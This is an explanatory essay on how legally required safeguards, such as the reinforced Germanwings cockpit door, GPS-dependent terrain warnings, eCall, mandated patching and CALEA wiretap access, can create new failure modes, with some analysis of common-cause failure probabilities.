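# How safety mandates can create new failure modes in AI and other automated systems

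## How can a safety rule create a new way to fail?

A safety mandate is a law, regulation or official order that requires something to be done to reduce harm. Such mandates govern aircraft, medical devices, cars, financial markets and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Most of them require somebody to add something to a system, such as a part, a data link, a procedure or a person who has to approve a decision. The addition can break, or it can cause harm by working as designed in a situation its designers didn't foresee. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can stop doing what it should or do what it should not, and some failure modes exist only because a rule required the feature behind them. Aviation has unusually good records of these, and one crash shows how they arise.

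### The locked door on flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA), reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot turned the selected altitude down to 100 feet, the lowest setting an A320 accepts, and the autopilot began to descend. The door buzzer sounded about four minutes after the captain had left, followed by four calls on the cabin interphone, six rounds of knocking and, near the end, five bursts of what sounded like violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not respond to any of these, or to air traffic controllers calling on three frequencies. Less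 than eleven minutes after the captain left the cockpit, the aircraft struck a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The door that held was required by law. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets worldwide aviation standards, amended its rules. Large passenger aircraft must now have a cockpit door that withstands small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and either pilot must be able to lock and unlock it from their station. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the first to make this binding, and the European Union followed. Regulators did consider that pilots might collapse, and the American and European rules require some means of emergency access.

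On the Germanwings aircraft, crew members used a keypad to request entry to the cockpit. The ordinary code sounded a buzzer for one second, and the pilots looked at a camera image and moved a switch to UNLOCK or LOCK. An emergency code, provided in case the pilots were unconscious, sounded the buzzer for fifteen seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds if nobody inside had touched the switch. If somebody inside chose LOCK, the door stayed shut and the keypad was disabled for five minutes. Choosing LOCK again restarted the five minutes.

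The design therefore assumed that if nobody inside responded, the pilots were incapacitated and the door should open, and that if somebody inside refused entry, a hijacker was outside and the door should stay shut. But a conscious pilot who is himself the danger can also refuse entry, and the lock then protects him. The BEA's investigators concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." They found that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, either when they first wrote the rules or when they later refined them.

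The lock had also created a coupling, a link through which trouble in one part of a system quickly causes trouble in another. If one pilot was ill, a second pilot a few metres away could at least try to deal with it when the door was an ordinary one. The reinforced door made the safety of the whole aircraft depend on the state of mind of whoever was next to the switch.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates flying in the EU, later had contractors assess how security measures affect safety. Their report, *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, finished in September 2025, rates the reinforced door "high negative". The contractors ticked three of the five criteria on their form: a direct effect on the aircraft, a documented history of accidents, and the need for many countermeasures. They left the box for severe consequences blank, although they connect the door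 with two fatal crashes. They also mention a 2013 Air India flight on which the door failed in the locked position, and 93% of the crew members they surveyed thought the door made emergencies harder to manage. They still did not question the door itself, because they weighed these problems against the intrusions it prevents.

### The second person in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA issued a one-page bulletin, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It recommended that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit and then either keep two authorised persons inside at all times or find an equivalent measure. In practice, a flight attendant usually enters the cockpit when a pilot leaves. The bulletin also asked airlines to assess and mitigate any additional risks from the new procedure, so the agency recognised from the start that it could have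 a further unintended effect.

In EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, published in July 2015, senior representatives of airlines, crews, authorities and the medical profession could point to no reported incident caused by keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. Airlines in many countries had used the procedure for years, some since 2001. The task force advised keeping the recommendation and evaluating it after a year.

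EASA asked the industry and the public whether the two-person cockpit procedure worked. Its *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers more than 3,700 answers, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep the pilots' answers from dominating the results, the agency also drew up a weighted group of 268 respondents that included every airline, national authority and trade association. Of these, 165 did not find the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Among all the respondents who saw new risks, the most common worry was security. Others mentioned distraction, heavier workload for cabin crew and the lack of a clear procedure for the flight attendant to follow in the cockpit. In July 2016 the agency relaxed its advice. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that each airline was to carry out a risk assessment and could then keep the two-person procedure as one possible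 measure.

The agency held that position for almost ten years, then reversed it in May 2026. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends, but still does not require, two authorised persons in the cockpit at all times. The bulletin lists four occurrences in which a pilot was alone in the cockpit: an incident at Transavia in 2012, the LAM Mozambique crash of 2013, the Germanwings crash, and an incident at Lufthansa in 2024. The agency now judges that two-person policies have not introduced risks that outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. It cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the policy is mandatory, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily.

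The survey collected opinions, mostly from the people whom the measure put under observation, and EASA warned that the results might not represent the sector. The 2026 bulletin draws on operating experience, which is better evidence of what goes wrong, but EASA gives no counts, and a moment of distraction that leads to nothing is unlikely to be recorded. Based on what the regulators have published, the feared failure mode is plausible but undemonstrated, while the one the measure was supposed to prevent has killed people.

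### What counts as a new failure mode

Several common objections to safety rules have nothing to do with new failure modes. Some rules cost too much. The BEA considered moving the reinforced door back so that a lavatory would lie inside the protected area. Passengers would lose that lavatory, but this is only an expense. Other rules do not work. Still others may lead people to take more risks because they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. The danger then comes from the change in behaviour, and the safeguard itself may work as intended.

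A rule that fails to prevent harm is different from a rule that creates a new way to fail, and the medical side of the Germanwings case contains something of both. European rules require a pilot whose health declines between examinations to seek the advice of an aeromedical examiner, a doctor who certifies pilots as fit to fly. Two weeks before the crash, a physician diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. The co-pilot told neither an examiner nor his employer. The rule did not work, but he would have flown without it too. The BEA, which investigated the crash, also reports evidence that some depressed pilots refuse medication because taking it would ground them. These pilots fly untreated because of a rule meant to keep unfit pilots on the ground, which is a new failure mode. The co-pilot does not quite fit this pattern, since he had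 prescriptions for antidepressants, but the investigators list his probable fear of losing his right to fly among the factors that may have contributed.

### Attributing a failure to a rule

It is not enough that a rule existed and an accident followed. To attribute a failure to a rule one has to answer three questions:

1. What did the text of the rule demand?
2. Was the demanded feature part of the causal chain?
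3. What would probably have happened without it?

The ICAO text required a cockpit door that resists forced entry and that either pilot can lock, but it did not require a keypad that stops working for five minutes. Most operators complied by installing an electromechanical lock with a keypad, and each airline could set the lock's parameters on its A320s.

In the "Causes" section of its report, the BEA writes that security requirements led to a cockpit door design that made entry impossible before impact. It lists the door after the co-pilot's deliberate act and the failure of medical certification to keep him from flying.

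When the buzzer sounded, the aircraft was still above 25,000 feet, under autopilot, with about six and a half minutes left. The captain would very likely have got through an old-style door, but it is less clear whether he would have saved the aircraft. The BEA searched for earlier events since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately endangered a flight, or may have done so, or was seriously affected by a mental disorder, and found twelve. In 1999, before the reinforced doors, an EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit of a Boeing 767 while the relief co-pilot was forcing it down. He pulled on the controls and asked the other man to pull with him, but 217 people died. On a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994 and a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the second pilot was in the cockpit the whole time and could not prevent the crash.

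The Germanwings co-pilot, however, was not wrestling with the controls, and his plan seems to have depended on being alone. On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he had already turned the selected altitude to 100 feet several times, apparently as a rehearsal. A door that the captain could open might have stopped the plan before it began. It is reasonable to conclude that the passengers would have had a much better chance without the mandated door, though they might still have died.

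A full answer to the third question must also include the times the door helped. In March 2012, three years before the same kind of lock shut out a healthy captain over the Alps, a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight over the United States, left the cockpit and then tried to use his code to get back in. EASA, describing what is evidently the same event, credits the manual lock with keeping him out.

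Cases also fall into three grades, according to how closely the feature that failed was tied to a law. A case is *required by law* if the feature itself was an explicit legal requirement. It is *driven by compliance* if the law set a goal and the operator chose the feature to meet it. It is a *voluntary counterpart* if nobody required the feature but it resembles one that a mandate would require.

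Germanwings belongs in the first grade, since the ICAO text includes both the strength of the door and the pilot's power to lock it. Taken alone, the disabled keypad would be "driven by compliance". The two-person procedure is a "voluntary counterpart" in Europe, where the regulator has only ever recommended it. The grounding of pilots who take antidepressants is harder to place, but "driven by compliance" fits best. European law allowed a pilot to fly on stable medication after full recovery, but not every country had a clear policy for this, so the rule pilots faced in practice was stricter than the legal text.

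### Theories of how safeguards cause accidents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the general observation to the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1936 that purposive social action always has consequences that nobody anticipated, some of them contrary to its aim. He attributed this partly to ignorance and partly to error, in particular the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. He added a cause that he called the "imperious immediacy of interest": people can want the intended result so badly that they do not consider any other. This describes the months after September 2001 rather well. The US government's rapid response team on aircraft security did consider the safety risks of a stronger door, but the urgency of the threat decided the matter. By the BEA's account, the team found those risks small in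 view of the new security risk.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a structural explanation in place of Merton's psychological one. Perrow sorted systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot readily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one disturbance sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties, and he called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built.

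His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It began when a relief valve stuck open, and operators then faced indicators that partly contradicted one another. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, point out that two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the confusion. Adding an instrument can therefore leave operators knowing less about the state of the plant.

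Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing such systems. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, central control reduces complexity but tightens coupling, while local control loosens coupling but adds complexity, and no organisation can fully have both kinds of control. A mandate is a strong form of central control. It puts the same feature into every aircraft, or every product in a market, which makes them simpler to understand as a group but gives them all the same weak point.

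The Germanwings crash only partly fits the description of a normal accident. The system was tightly coupled, but what happened was easy to understand, and the people hammering on the door could hardly have doubted what was wrong. The work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fits the case better. Leveson drew attention to accidents in which no component breaks, such as the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, which includes who can issue which commands and what information they act on. In her view, an accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within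 safe limits. She built a method of hazard analysis on this idea, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

The BEA found no system failure or fault on the A320 that could have contributed to the crash. The door resisted force and the lock responded to the switch. The problem was the allocation of control, which gave one person a command that nobody else could override. Testing the door's strength would not have revealed this.

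Researchers of high-reliability organisations are less pessimistic than Perrow. They study how some organisations run hazardous, complicated operations for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick identified, including making safety a real priority, building in redundancy, training constantly (often in simulators), and letting the people closest to a problem make the decisions. On this view, Perrow's dilemma is false because an organisation can centralise its goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

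Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two camps, which argues that they describe different periods in an organisation's life. In their account, a well-run organisation starts out with good procedures and follows them. Over the years its staff find quicker ways of working, and practice drifts from the written procedures, mostly without harm. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and they no longer can. High-reliability research describes how organisations resist the drift, and Perrow describes what may happen when they fail to. Shrivastava and colleagues reply that his claim that accidents are inevitable in the long run "is immaterial for practical purposes" if the long run exceeds the life of the system.

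The high-reliability side has the stronger argument on at least one point about mandates, which is that how a feature is introduced matters as much as what it is. EASA's one-page bulletin of 2015 covered the risks of the two-person procedure in a single sentence. The five-page version of 2026 asks airlines to define the second person's duties, keep that person out of the pilots' seats, train them to use oxygen masks and recognise an incapacitated pilot, and leave the senior cabin crew in the cabin. These conditions address one of the complaints made in 2016, that there was no clear procedure.

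But written conditions can decay too. Barkett and colleagues studied the Challenger launch decision, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They conclude that organisations can complete every safety process and still end in disaster, so adding rules alone is unlikely to be enough. However, they chose three famous disasters, and they concede that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Perrow's evidence and the Germanwings study have the same limitation.

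### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

Redundancy is on Weick's list of strengths, and the most natural thing for a regulator to require is a second safeguard in case the first fails. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, explained in 2004 why this can backfire at nuclear facilities, where the obvious response to a threat is to hire more guards. Each additional guard is one more insider who might be the threat. Guards who know that others are also on watch may be less careful. Managers who believe the site is now secure may run it in riskier ways, which is another case of risk compensation. The contractors who assessed the cockpit door for EASA raised the insider concern about the flight attendant who steps in for an absent pilot, because cabin crew undergo less rigorous medical checks than pilots and no psychological assessment.

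A further trouble with redundancy is the common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that everybody had assumed to be independent. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails with chance p when somebody needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with chance p². Now suppose that a fraction b of each safeguard's failures comes from an event that knocks out both at once. Then each fails for reasons of its own with chance (1−b)p, the shared event occurs with chance bp, and, leaving aside a negligible overlap between the two,

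chance both fail = ((1−b)p)² + bp

If two safeguards each fail with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction b = 0.1 of those failures come from a shared cause that disables both, then the probability that both fail separately is 0.000081 and the probability that the shared cause disables both is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the safeguards were independent.

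Making each safeguard more reliable helps less than one might hope. If each becomes ten times as reliable, so that p = 0.001, and b stays the same, the formula gives a total of about 0.0001. This is less than an elevenfold improvement, compared with a hundredfold if the failures were independent, because the shared term dominates and shrinks only in proportion to p. Adding a third and a fourth copy with the same weakness does not help either, since the total can never fall below bp.

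The formula also gives the largest chance of a new failure that a regulator can accept when requiring a second safeguard. A single safeguard lets harm through with chance 0.01, and a second lowers this to 0.0011, a reduction of about 0.0089. If the second safeguard adds a new failure mode that does equal harm, requiring it reduces overall risk only if the chance of that failure is below about 0.0089. This limit drops to about 0.005 when b = 0.5 and to zero when b = 1, at which point any new failure mode leaves people worse off than with one safeguard.

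These values are illustrative rather than measured, but the cockpit of flight 9525 came close to the last case. Airlines put two pilots on board so that one can take over from the other, and the emergency code was there in case nobody at the controls could respond. These safeguards were nominally separate, but once the captain had left the cockpit, both depended on one switch, and the person they were supposed to guard against was sitting beside it.

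Five kinds of requirement can bring additions like these into automated systems. The first makes a system depend on outside signals, links or updates. The second requires monitoring, logging or access for investigators. The third requires an automatic stop, and the fourth requires a warning or automatic correction. The fifth requires a human to approve what the system does or to take over from it.

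## What happens when a rule makes a system depend on outside signals, links or updates?

A service that is available 99.95% of the time is down for about 4.4 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose a rule now makes it depend on a data link that is available 99.9% of the time, and that the two fail independently. The service works only when both work, so

availability = 0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9985

and it is down for about 13 hours a year. Where an independent backup would reduce the downtime, a required link adds its own. The link in this example contributes 8.8 hours, twice as much as the service's own faults. The sum changes entirely if the service can carry on without the link, so the fallback, meaning what the system does when normal operation is halted, can matter more than the quality of the connection.

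The yearly average also leaves out when the outages happen. Suppose a link that carries emergency calls is down for 8.8 hours a year. If the outages came at random, about one call in a thousand would fail. But storms and power cuts bring down networks and hurt people at the same time. If all 8.8 hours fell within the 50 stormiest hours of the year, a call made in those hours would have about an 18% chance of failing (8.8/50). If a tenth of the year's emergency calls also came in those 50 hours, nearly 1.8% of all emergency calls would fail, about eighteen times the rate for random outages. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does occur. In December 2025, a San Francisco blackout disrupted traffic and left robotaxis waiting in it for remote confirmation.

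### Terrain warnings and false satellite signals

Regulators began requiring terrain-warning systems after pilots repeatedly flew sound aircraft into mountains, a type of accident called controlled flight into terrain. Early versions measured the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a cliff ahead. International and US rules now require large passenger aircraft to carry a version that also warns of terrain ahead. It compares the flight path with a stored map of the terrain instead of sensing it directly, and it usually gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation such as GPS.

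A false satellite signal can turn this protection into a hazard in five steps.

1. Somebody, often a military force, broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals. This is spoofing. Jamming, by contrast, only blocks the real signals.
2. The aircraft's receiver computes a false position, height or time.
3. The warning computer looks up the terrain around the false position. If the stored ground appears to lie in the aircraft's path, the system calls out "Pull up". An airliner at 35,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth, so at cruise the false height must do part of the work.
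4. The crew, whose training is to climb at once and investigate afterwards, may leave their assigned altitude.
5. After enough false alarms, crews stop believing the warning or switch off the part that looks ahead.

Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes such alarms sounding while aircraft fly at a safe height on routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. On 27 July 2025, near Tel Aviv, both GPS units on a Boeing 737 failed and the crew got a "Pull up" warning, according to an Aviation Herald report republished in the RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again*.

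The fourth step also affects other aircraft. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin of 3 July, mentions spurious warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing, some of which led to fast climbs not coordinated with air traffic control. The bulletin adds that a "Pull up" warning takes priority over a traffic alert. An aircraft can therefore climb towards other aircraft while the alert about them has lower priority. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, cautioned in January 2026 that spoofing may also feed wrong data into the collision-avoidance system itself. Boeing (2026) lists spurious terrain alerts alongside loss of the signal that reports an aircraft's position and loss of some automatic approach capability. These functions all depend on the same faint satellite signal, which makes spoofing a common-cause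 failure.

In 2024 the GPS Spoofing Workgroup, convened by the flight-operations network OPSGROUP, named degraded terrain warning as its greatest safety concern. It found that the warning system did not work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returned, and called the number of false alerts "astounding". Its members saw crews starting to treat the risk as normal. The workgroup's crew guidance (2024) included switching off the look-ahead mode at cruise altitude to prevent false alerts, if the procedure had been approved. This removes little protection at cruise, where there is no terrain to hit. But false alerts also occur on approach, where crews need the warning most, and a misleading position can persist after the aircraft has left the affected area.

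How often this happens is hard to establish, because most published figures count satellite interference in general, not false terrain warnings. The Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines pilots, put interference incidents at a few dozen a day in 2023, hundreds a day in early 2024 and more than a thousand a day by late 2024, with incidents continuing into 2025. EASA and the International Air Transport Association jointly reported in June 2025 that GPS signal losses rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. EASA's 2026 bulletin describes a further increase in the severity, intensity and sophistication of interference but gives no figure. Better counts would need better reports, and NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, has encouraged operators to describe the equipment affected and how crews responded.

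EASA's advice is largely about restoring independence from satellite signals. It recommends that crews check their position by other means and that airlines, before flying into an affected area, make sure backup equipment works and does not itself rely on those signals. It also recommends that states keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems running, and that manufacturers assess what happens when several systems degrade together. These are only recommendations, as EASA does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive, though it reserves the right to issue one.

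The case is "driven by compliance" because the rules call for a warning that looks ahead, and satellite position is the usual way to supply one. The evidence supports the narrow criticism that regulators required a function without ensuring that it could recognise a false input. Nobody in this dispute wants the warning removed, and the workgroup's main fear was that crews would lose its protection.

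### Emergency calls on disappearing networks

The European Union's emergency-call system for cars, eCall, depends on a link that is due to be retired. Regulation (EU) 2015/758 has required eCall in new models of cars and light vans since 31 March 2018. When sensors detect a serious crash, the car dials 112, sends its location and direction of travel, and opens a voice line to an emergency operator.

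The original eCall standards assumed a conventional phone call over a 2G or 3G mobile network, with crash data sent as tones in the voice channel. 4G and 5G networks carry voice as data packets, and older eCall units cannot use them. Operators are closing the old networks to free radio spectrum. Germany's operators switched off 3G in 2021, leaving older units there with only 2G.

The Commission changed the standards in 2024 through Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180. New models must have a 4G- and 5G-capable version from 1 January 2026, and all new cars from 1 January 2027. The rules do not require owners or manufacturers to convert cars already on the road. The average car in the EU is more than twelve years old, which means many vehicles with the old equipment will still be in use in the late 2030s, well after many of the planned closures.

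The average availability of the link doesn't show whether a call from one of these cars will work. Where the last compatible network has closed, every call fails, and a driver who has never crashed has little reason to notice. The feature is "required by law", and the binding standards required it to depend on the old networks.

Still, a car whose eCall unit has no network is roughly as safe as a car built before the mandate. Its occupants lose a benefit, and the only new hazard is that somebody who believes the car has already called for help may delay phoning. The Commission has estimated that eCall shortens emergency response by about 40% in urban areas and 50% in the countryside, so the case for requiring it remains strong. But the original rule lacked a plan for equipment that is still in use after its network shuts down.

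### Open access to car data in Massachusetts

A required link can also give intruders a way in. In November 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law on telematics, the systems through which cars send data wirelessly to their manufacturers. The law was meant to promote competition in the repair trade rather than safety, but it raises the same engineering question as a safety mandate. From model year 2022, cars with telematics sold in the state must have a standardised, open-access platform. Owners, and independent repairers with their permission, must be able to use it to retrieve mechanical data and send commands for maintenance, diagnosis and repair.

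In June 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, wrote to 22 vehicle manufacturers that the law conflicted with their federal safety obligations. The agency was concerned that an attacker could use open remote access to command steering, acceleration or braking on many vehicles at once. A flaw in a platform that every manufacturer must offer might expose a fleet, whereas a mechanic using a cable can tamper with only one car at a time.

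NHTSA changed its position within about ten weeks. In a letter to the state attorney general's office that August, it accepted that manufacturers could comply safely by giving access over a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth. Repairers would still get the data, but anyone sending commands would have to be near the car, which removes most of the danger of a mass attack. The agency also wanted manufacturers to have reasonable time to develop such a link.

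The security concern had a basis in fact. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep from miles away, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But the researchers got in through the manufacturer's own connection, years before any open-access rule applied to it, so their attack is evidence against remote links in general at least as much as against open ones. No attack through a platform built for the Massachusetts law is publicly known.

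Subaru and Kia responded to the Massachusetts law by disabling telematics in new cars sold to buyers in the state, so those drivers lost services that included automatic crash notification. NHTSA had warned in June that disabling telematics had safety drawbacks. The loss of crash notification is "driven by compliance", since the law did not require anyone to remove the link. A remote attack through the mandated platform would be "required by law" if one occurred, although the agency's second letter suggests that manufacturers can avoid most of that risk through design.

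The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, had sued soon after the vote, arguing that federal safety and clean-air law overrode the state's law. A federal judge in Boston dismissed the suit in February 2025, and the association appealed.

### Pacemakers and the cost of an update

Somebody has to keep a connected device secure. Since March 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made this a legal duty for manufacturers seeking approval of connected medical devices. They must have a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities, supply a list of the device's software components and make updates available. They may release routine fixes on a regular cycle, but they must patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risk as soon as possible.

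An update can also break the device. The best-documented example predates the duty. In August 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for Abbott pacemakers formerly sold by St. Jude Medical. About 465,000 of these pacemakers were in use in the United States. The firmware addressed flaws that somebody within radio range could have exploited to drain the battery or change the pacing. Installing it took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

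The FDA published failure rates from the company's earlier firmware updates. Applied to all 465,000 US devices, they imply the following.

| Result of the update | Rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

The flaw that the update was meant to fix had no known victims. If total loss of function and a successful attack are equally bad, a patient benefits from the update only if the chance of an attack over the remaining life of the device exceeds 3 in 100,000. Nobody could measure that chance. An attacker had to be close to the patient, which is a reason to estimate it as low, but publicity about the flaw is a reason to estimate it as higher.

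The two harms are not really equal, however, because a clinician is present if a pacemaker fails during an update but would not be during an attack. The FDA advised that patients who depend on constant pacing get the update where temporary pacing was available. It did not recommend removing the devices, and it left the decision about updating to patients and their doctors. That was sensible for ordinary patients, because the two risks were close, but a person at particular risk of being targeted had more reason to accept the update.

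The FDA approved the pacemaker update, but no law required patients to have it. Section 524B keeps that choice by requiring manufacturers to offer patches without requiring hospitals to install each one, so a doctor can still decline an update that would endanger a particular patient.

### Ordered and voluntary patches in 2026

US civilian federal agencies face stricter rules. *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 10 June, sets patching deadlines by four criteria: whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. Agencies must patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations within three days. In AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*,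 CISA official Chris Butera argues that defenders cannot take weeks to fix flaws that attackers can exploit autonomously, now that AI has shortened the time available.

The directive soon applied to PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. On 21 October, its developers released a patch for two flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on Monday 26 October and ordered civilian agencies to patch by Thursday. The agency urged everyone else to patch or, if they could not, take systems offline. Dozens of governments and businesses had already taken websites down. By then, thousands of attacks had failed and none had been confirmed as successful, although several experts had worked out how to exploit the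 bugs.

A run of outages three weeks later made patching itself look dangerous, though only one of them has been publicly linked to a security patch. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), reviews the outages and the explanations given for them.

| Outage, November 2026 | Reported cause | Order and grade |
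|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 11–12 November | Defect in a July update | No known order; voluntary counterpart |
| FAA network, 13 November | Fault during a network upgrade | No known order; voluntary counterpart |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | No known link to an update |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Not explained | No known link to an update |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | No known order; voluntary counterpart |
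| Marriott, 17 November | "Technical issue" | No known link to an update |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | PHP patching | Outside CISA's order; voluntary counterpart |

The Microsoft failure was the widest, reaching 74 countries according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft (2026) explains in its incident report that the defect existed only in a configuration that its email service used. It lay dormant until planned maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the same servers, and North American use peaked. The servers stopped responding under the extra load, although each condition was normal and all three together should have been harmless. Testing an update on the day of release could easily miss such a fault.

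Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, report that L3Harris, an FAA contractor, was updating old technology at a remote location. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who described an update followed by a reboot, a crash and an outage. The outage led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. However, the update was a modernisation project, and nothing published connects it with a security deadline.

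The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, is the harder case. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's internal classified network was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed this to systems that did not restart as expected after PHP patching. But CISA's directive exempts national security systems. The NSA's own advisory (NSA, 2026) is worded as recommendations, but it calls the risk serious enough "to require immediate patching" across the US government. The NSA's director has separate authority to issue binding orders for national security systems, and these orders need not be public. The published evidence indicates that the patching was voluntary but done under heavy official pressure.

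That pressure may not have suited the network. CISA treats public exposure as one of its four criteria because outsiders can reach an exposed server directly. They can't reach an internal classified network that way, so the NSA probably had more time to test the patch than the operator of a public website did.

None of these outages can be traced to a patch that an authority is known to have ordered. They show that updates can bring down large systems, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 already had, but they are weak evidence against mandatory patching. The concern is that a deadline leaves less time for testing and makes many organisations install the same change at once, so that one bad patch becomes a common-cause failure. CISA's directive limits this risk by being selective. According to AFCEA, the agency found that only about 1% of federal vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days,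 while more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

After the outages, the government chose to persuade companies rather than impose another rule. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin planned a call with companies about warning customers before large upgrades, and told Congress that he was not pressuring them to do so. Advance notice would give customers time to arrange a fallback, though it would not stop a bad update from failing.

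## What happens when a rule requires monitoring, logging or access for investigators?

Equipment that only monitors a system can still do harm, even though it doesn't steer, brake or trade. Intruders can use the access built for investigators or steal the stored records. Monitoring software can also bring down the system it observes without any intruder, because both run on the same computers. More such equipment is coming. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and a proposed US law on shutting down AI systems would make companies preserve telemetry, the measurements that a system sends about its own operation.

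### Wiretap systems and intruders

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required US telephone companies to be able to intercept a customer's calls when a court authorises it. The duty now also covers broadband providers. The law firm Alston & Bird describes it as a duty of design, because companies must build the capability into their equipment, facilities and services. A company employee, rather than the police, has to activate each interception.

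Law enforcement agencies argue for built-in interception partly because a phone conversation usually leaves nothing to seize afterwards. If the phone company can't intercept it as it happens, the evidence is lost, even when investigators of kidnappings, drug trafficking or terrorism have a court order. Congress passed CALEA in 1994 because digital switching and mobile phones were making the old method, a physical tap on a copper line, unworkable. A built-in function can also intercept one suspect's calls without intercepting other customers' calls, as CALEA requires. And police who can't get a call from the company have more reason to break into phones through security flaws, which then stay open to criminals too.

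In November 2024, the FBI and CISA announced that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers, widely known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

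Such information could do serious damage, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from a list of wiretap targets which of its agents the United States is watching. But the copying does not prove that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Alston & Bird cite a Congressional Research Service report that the hackers may have infiltrated one, and letters in which a House committee told Verizon, AT&T and Lumen that the hackers had "potentially accessed" wiretap requests. Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI's description of the targeted data suggested an interest in foreign-intelligence surveillance, but by December officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information. If so, CALEA may have increased what the hackers could take without giving them a way in.

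In December 2024 the White House counted nine US telecommunications companies among the victims of the hacking campaign. In August 2025 CISA (2025) and agencies abroad published a joint advisory on the hackers' efforts to keep long-term access to networks. By then the FBI estimated that the whole campaign had affected about 200 US organisations and 80 countries. Neither figure shows how many wiretap systems the hackers reached. The law requires the interception capability, but its part in the break-in remains unproven.

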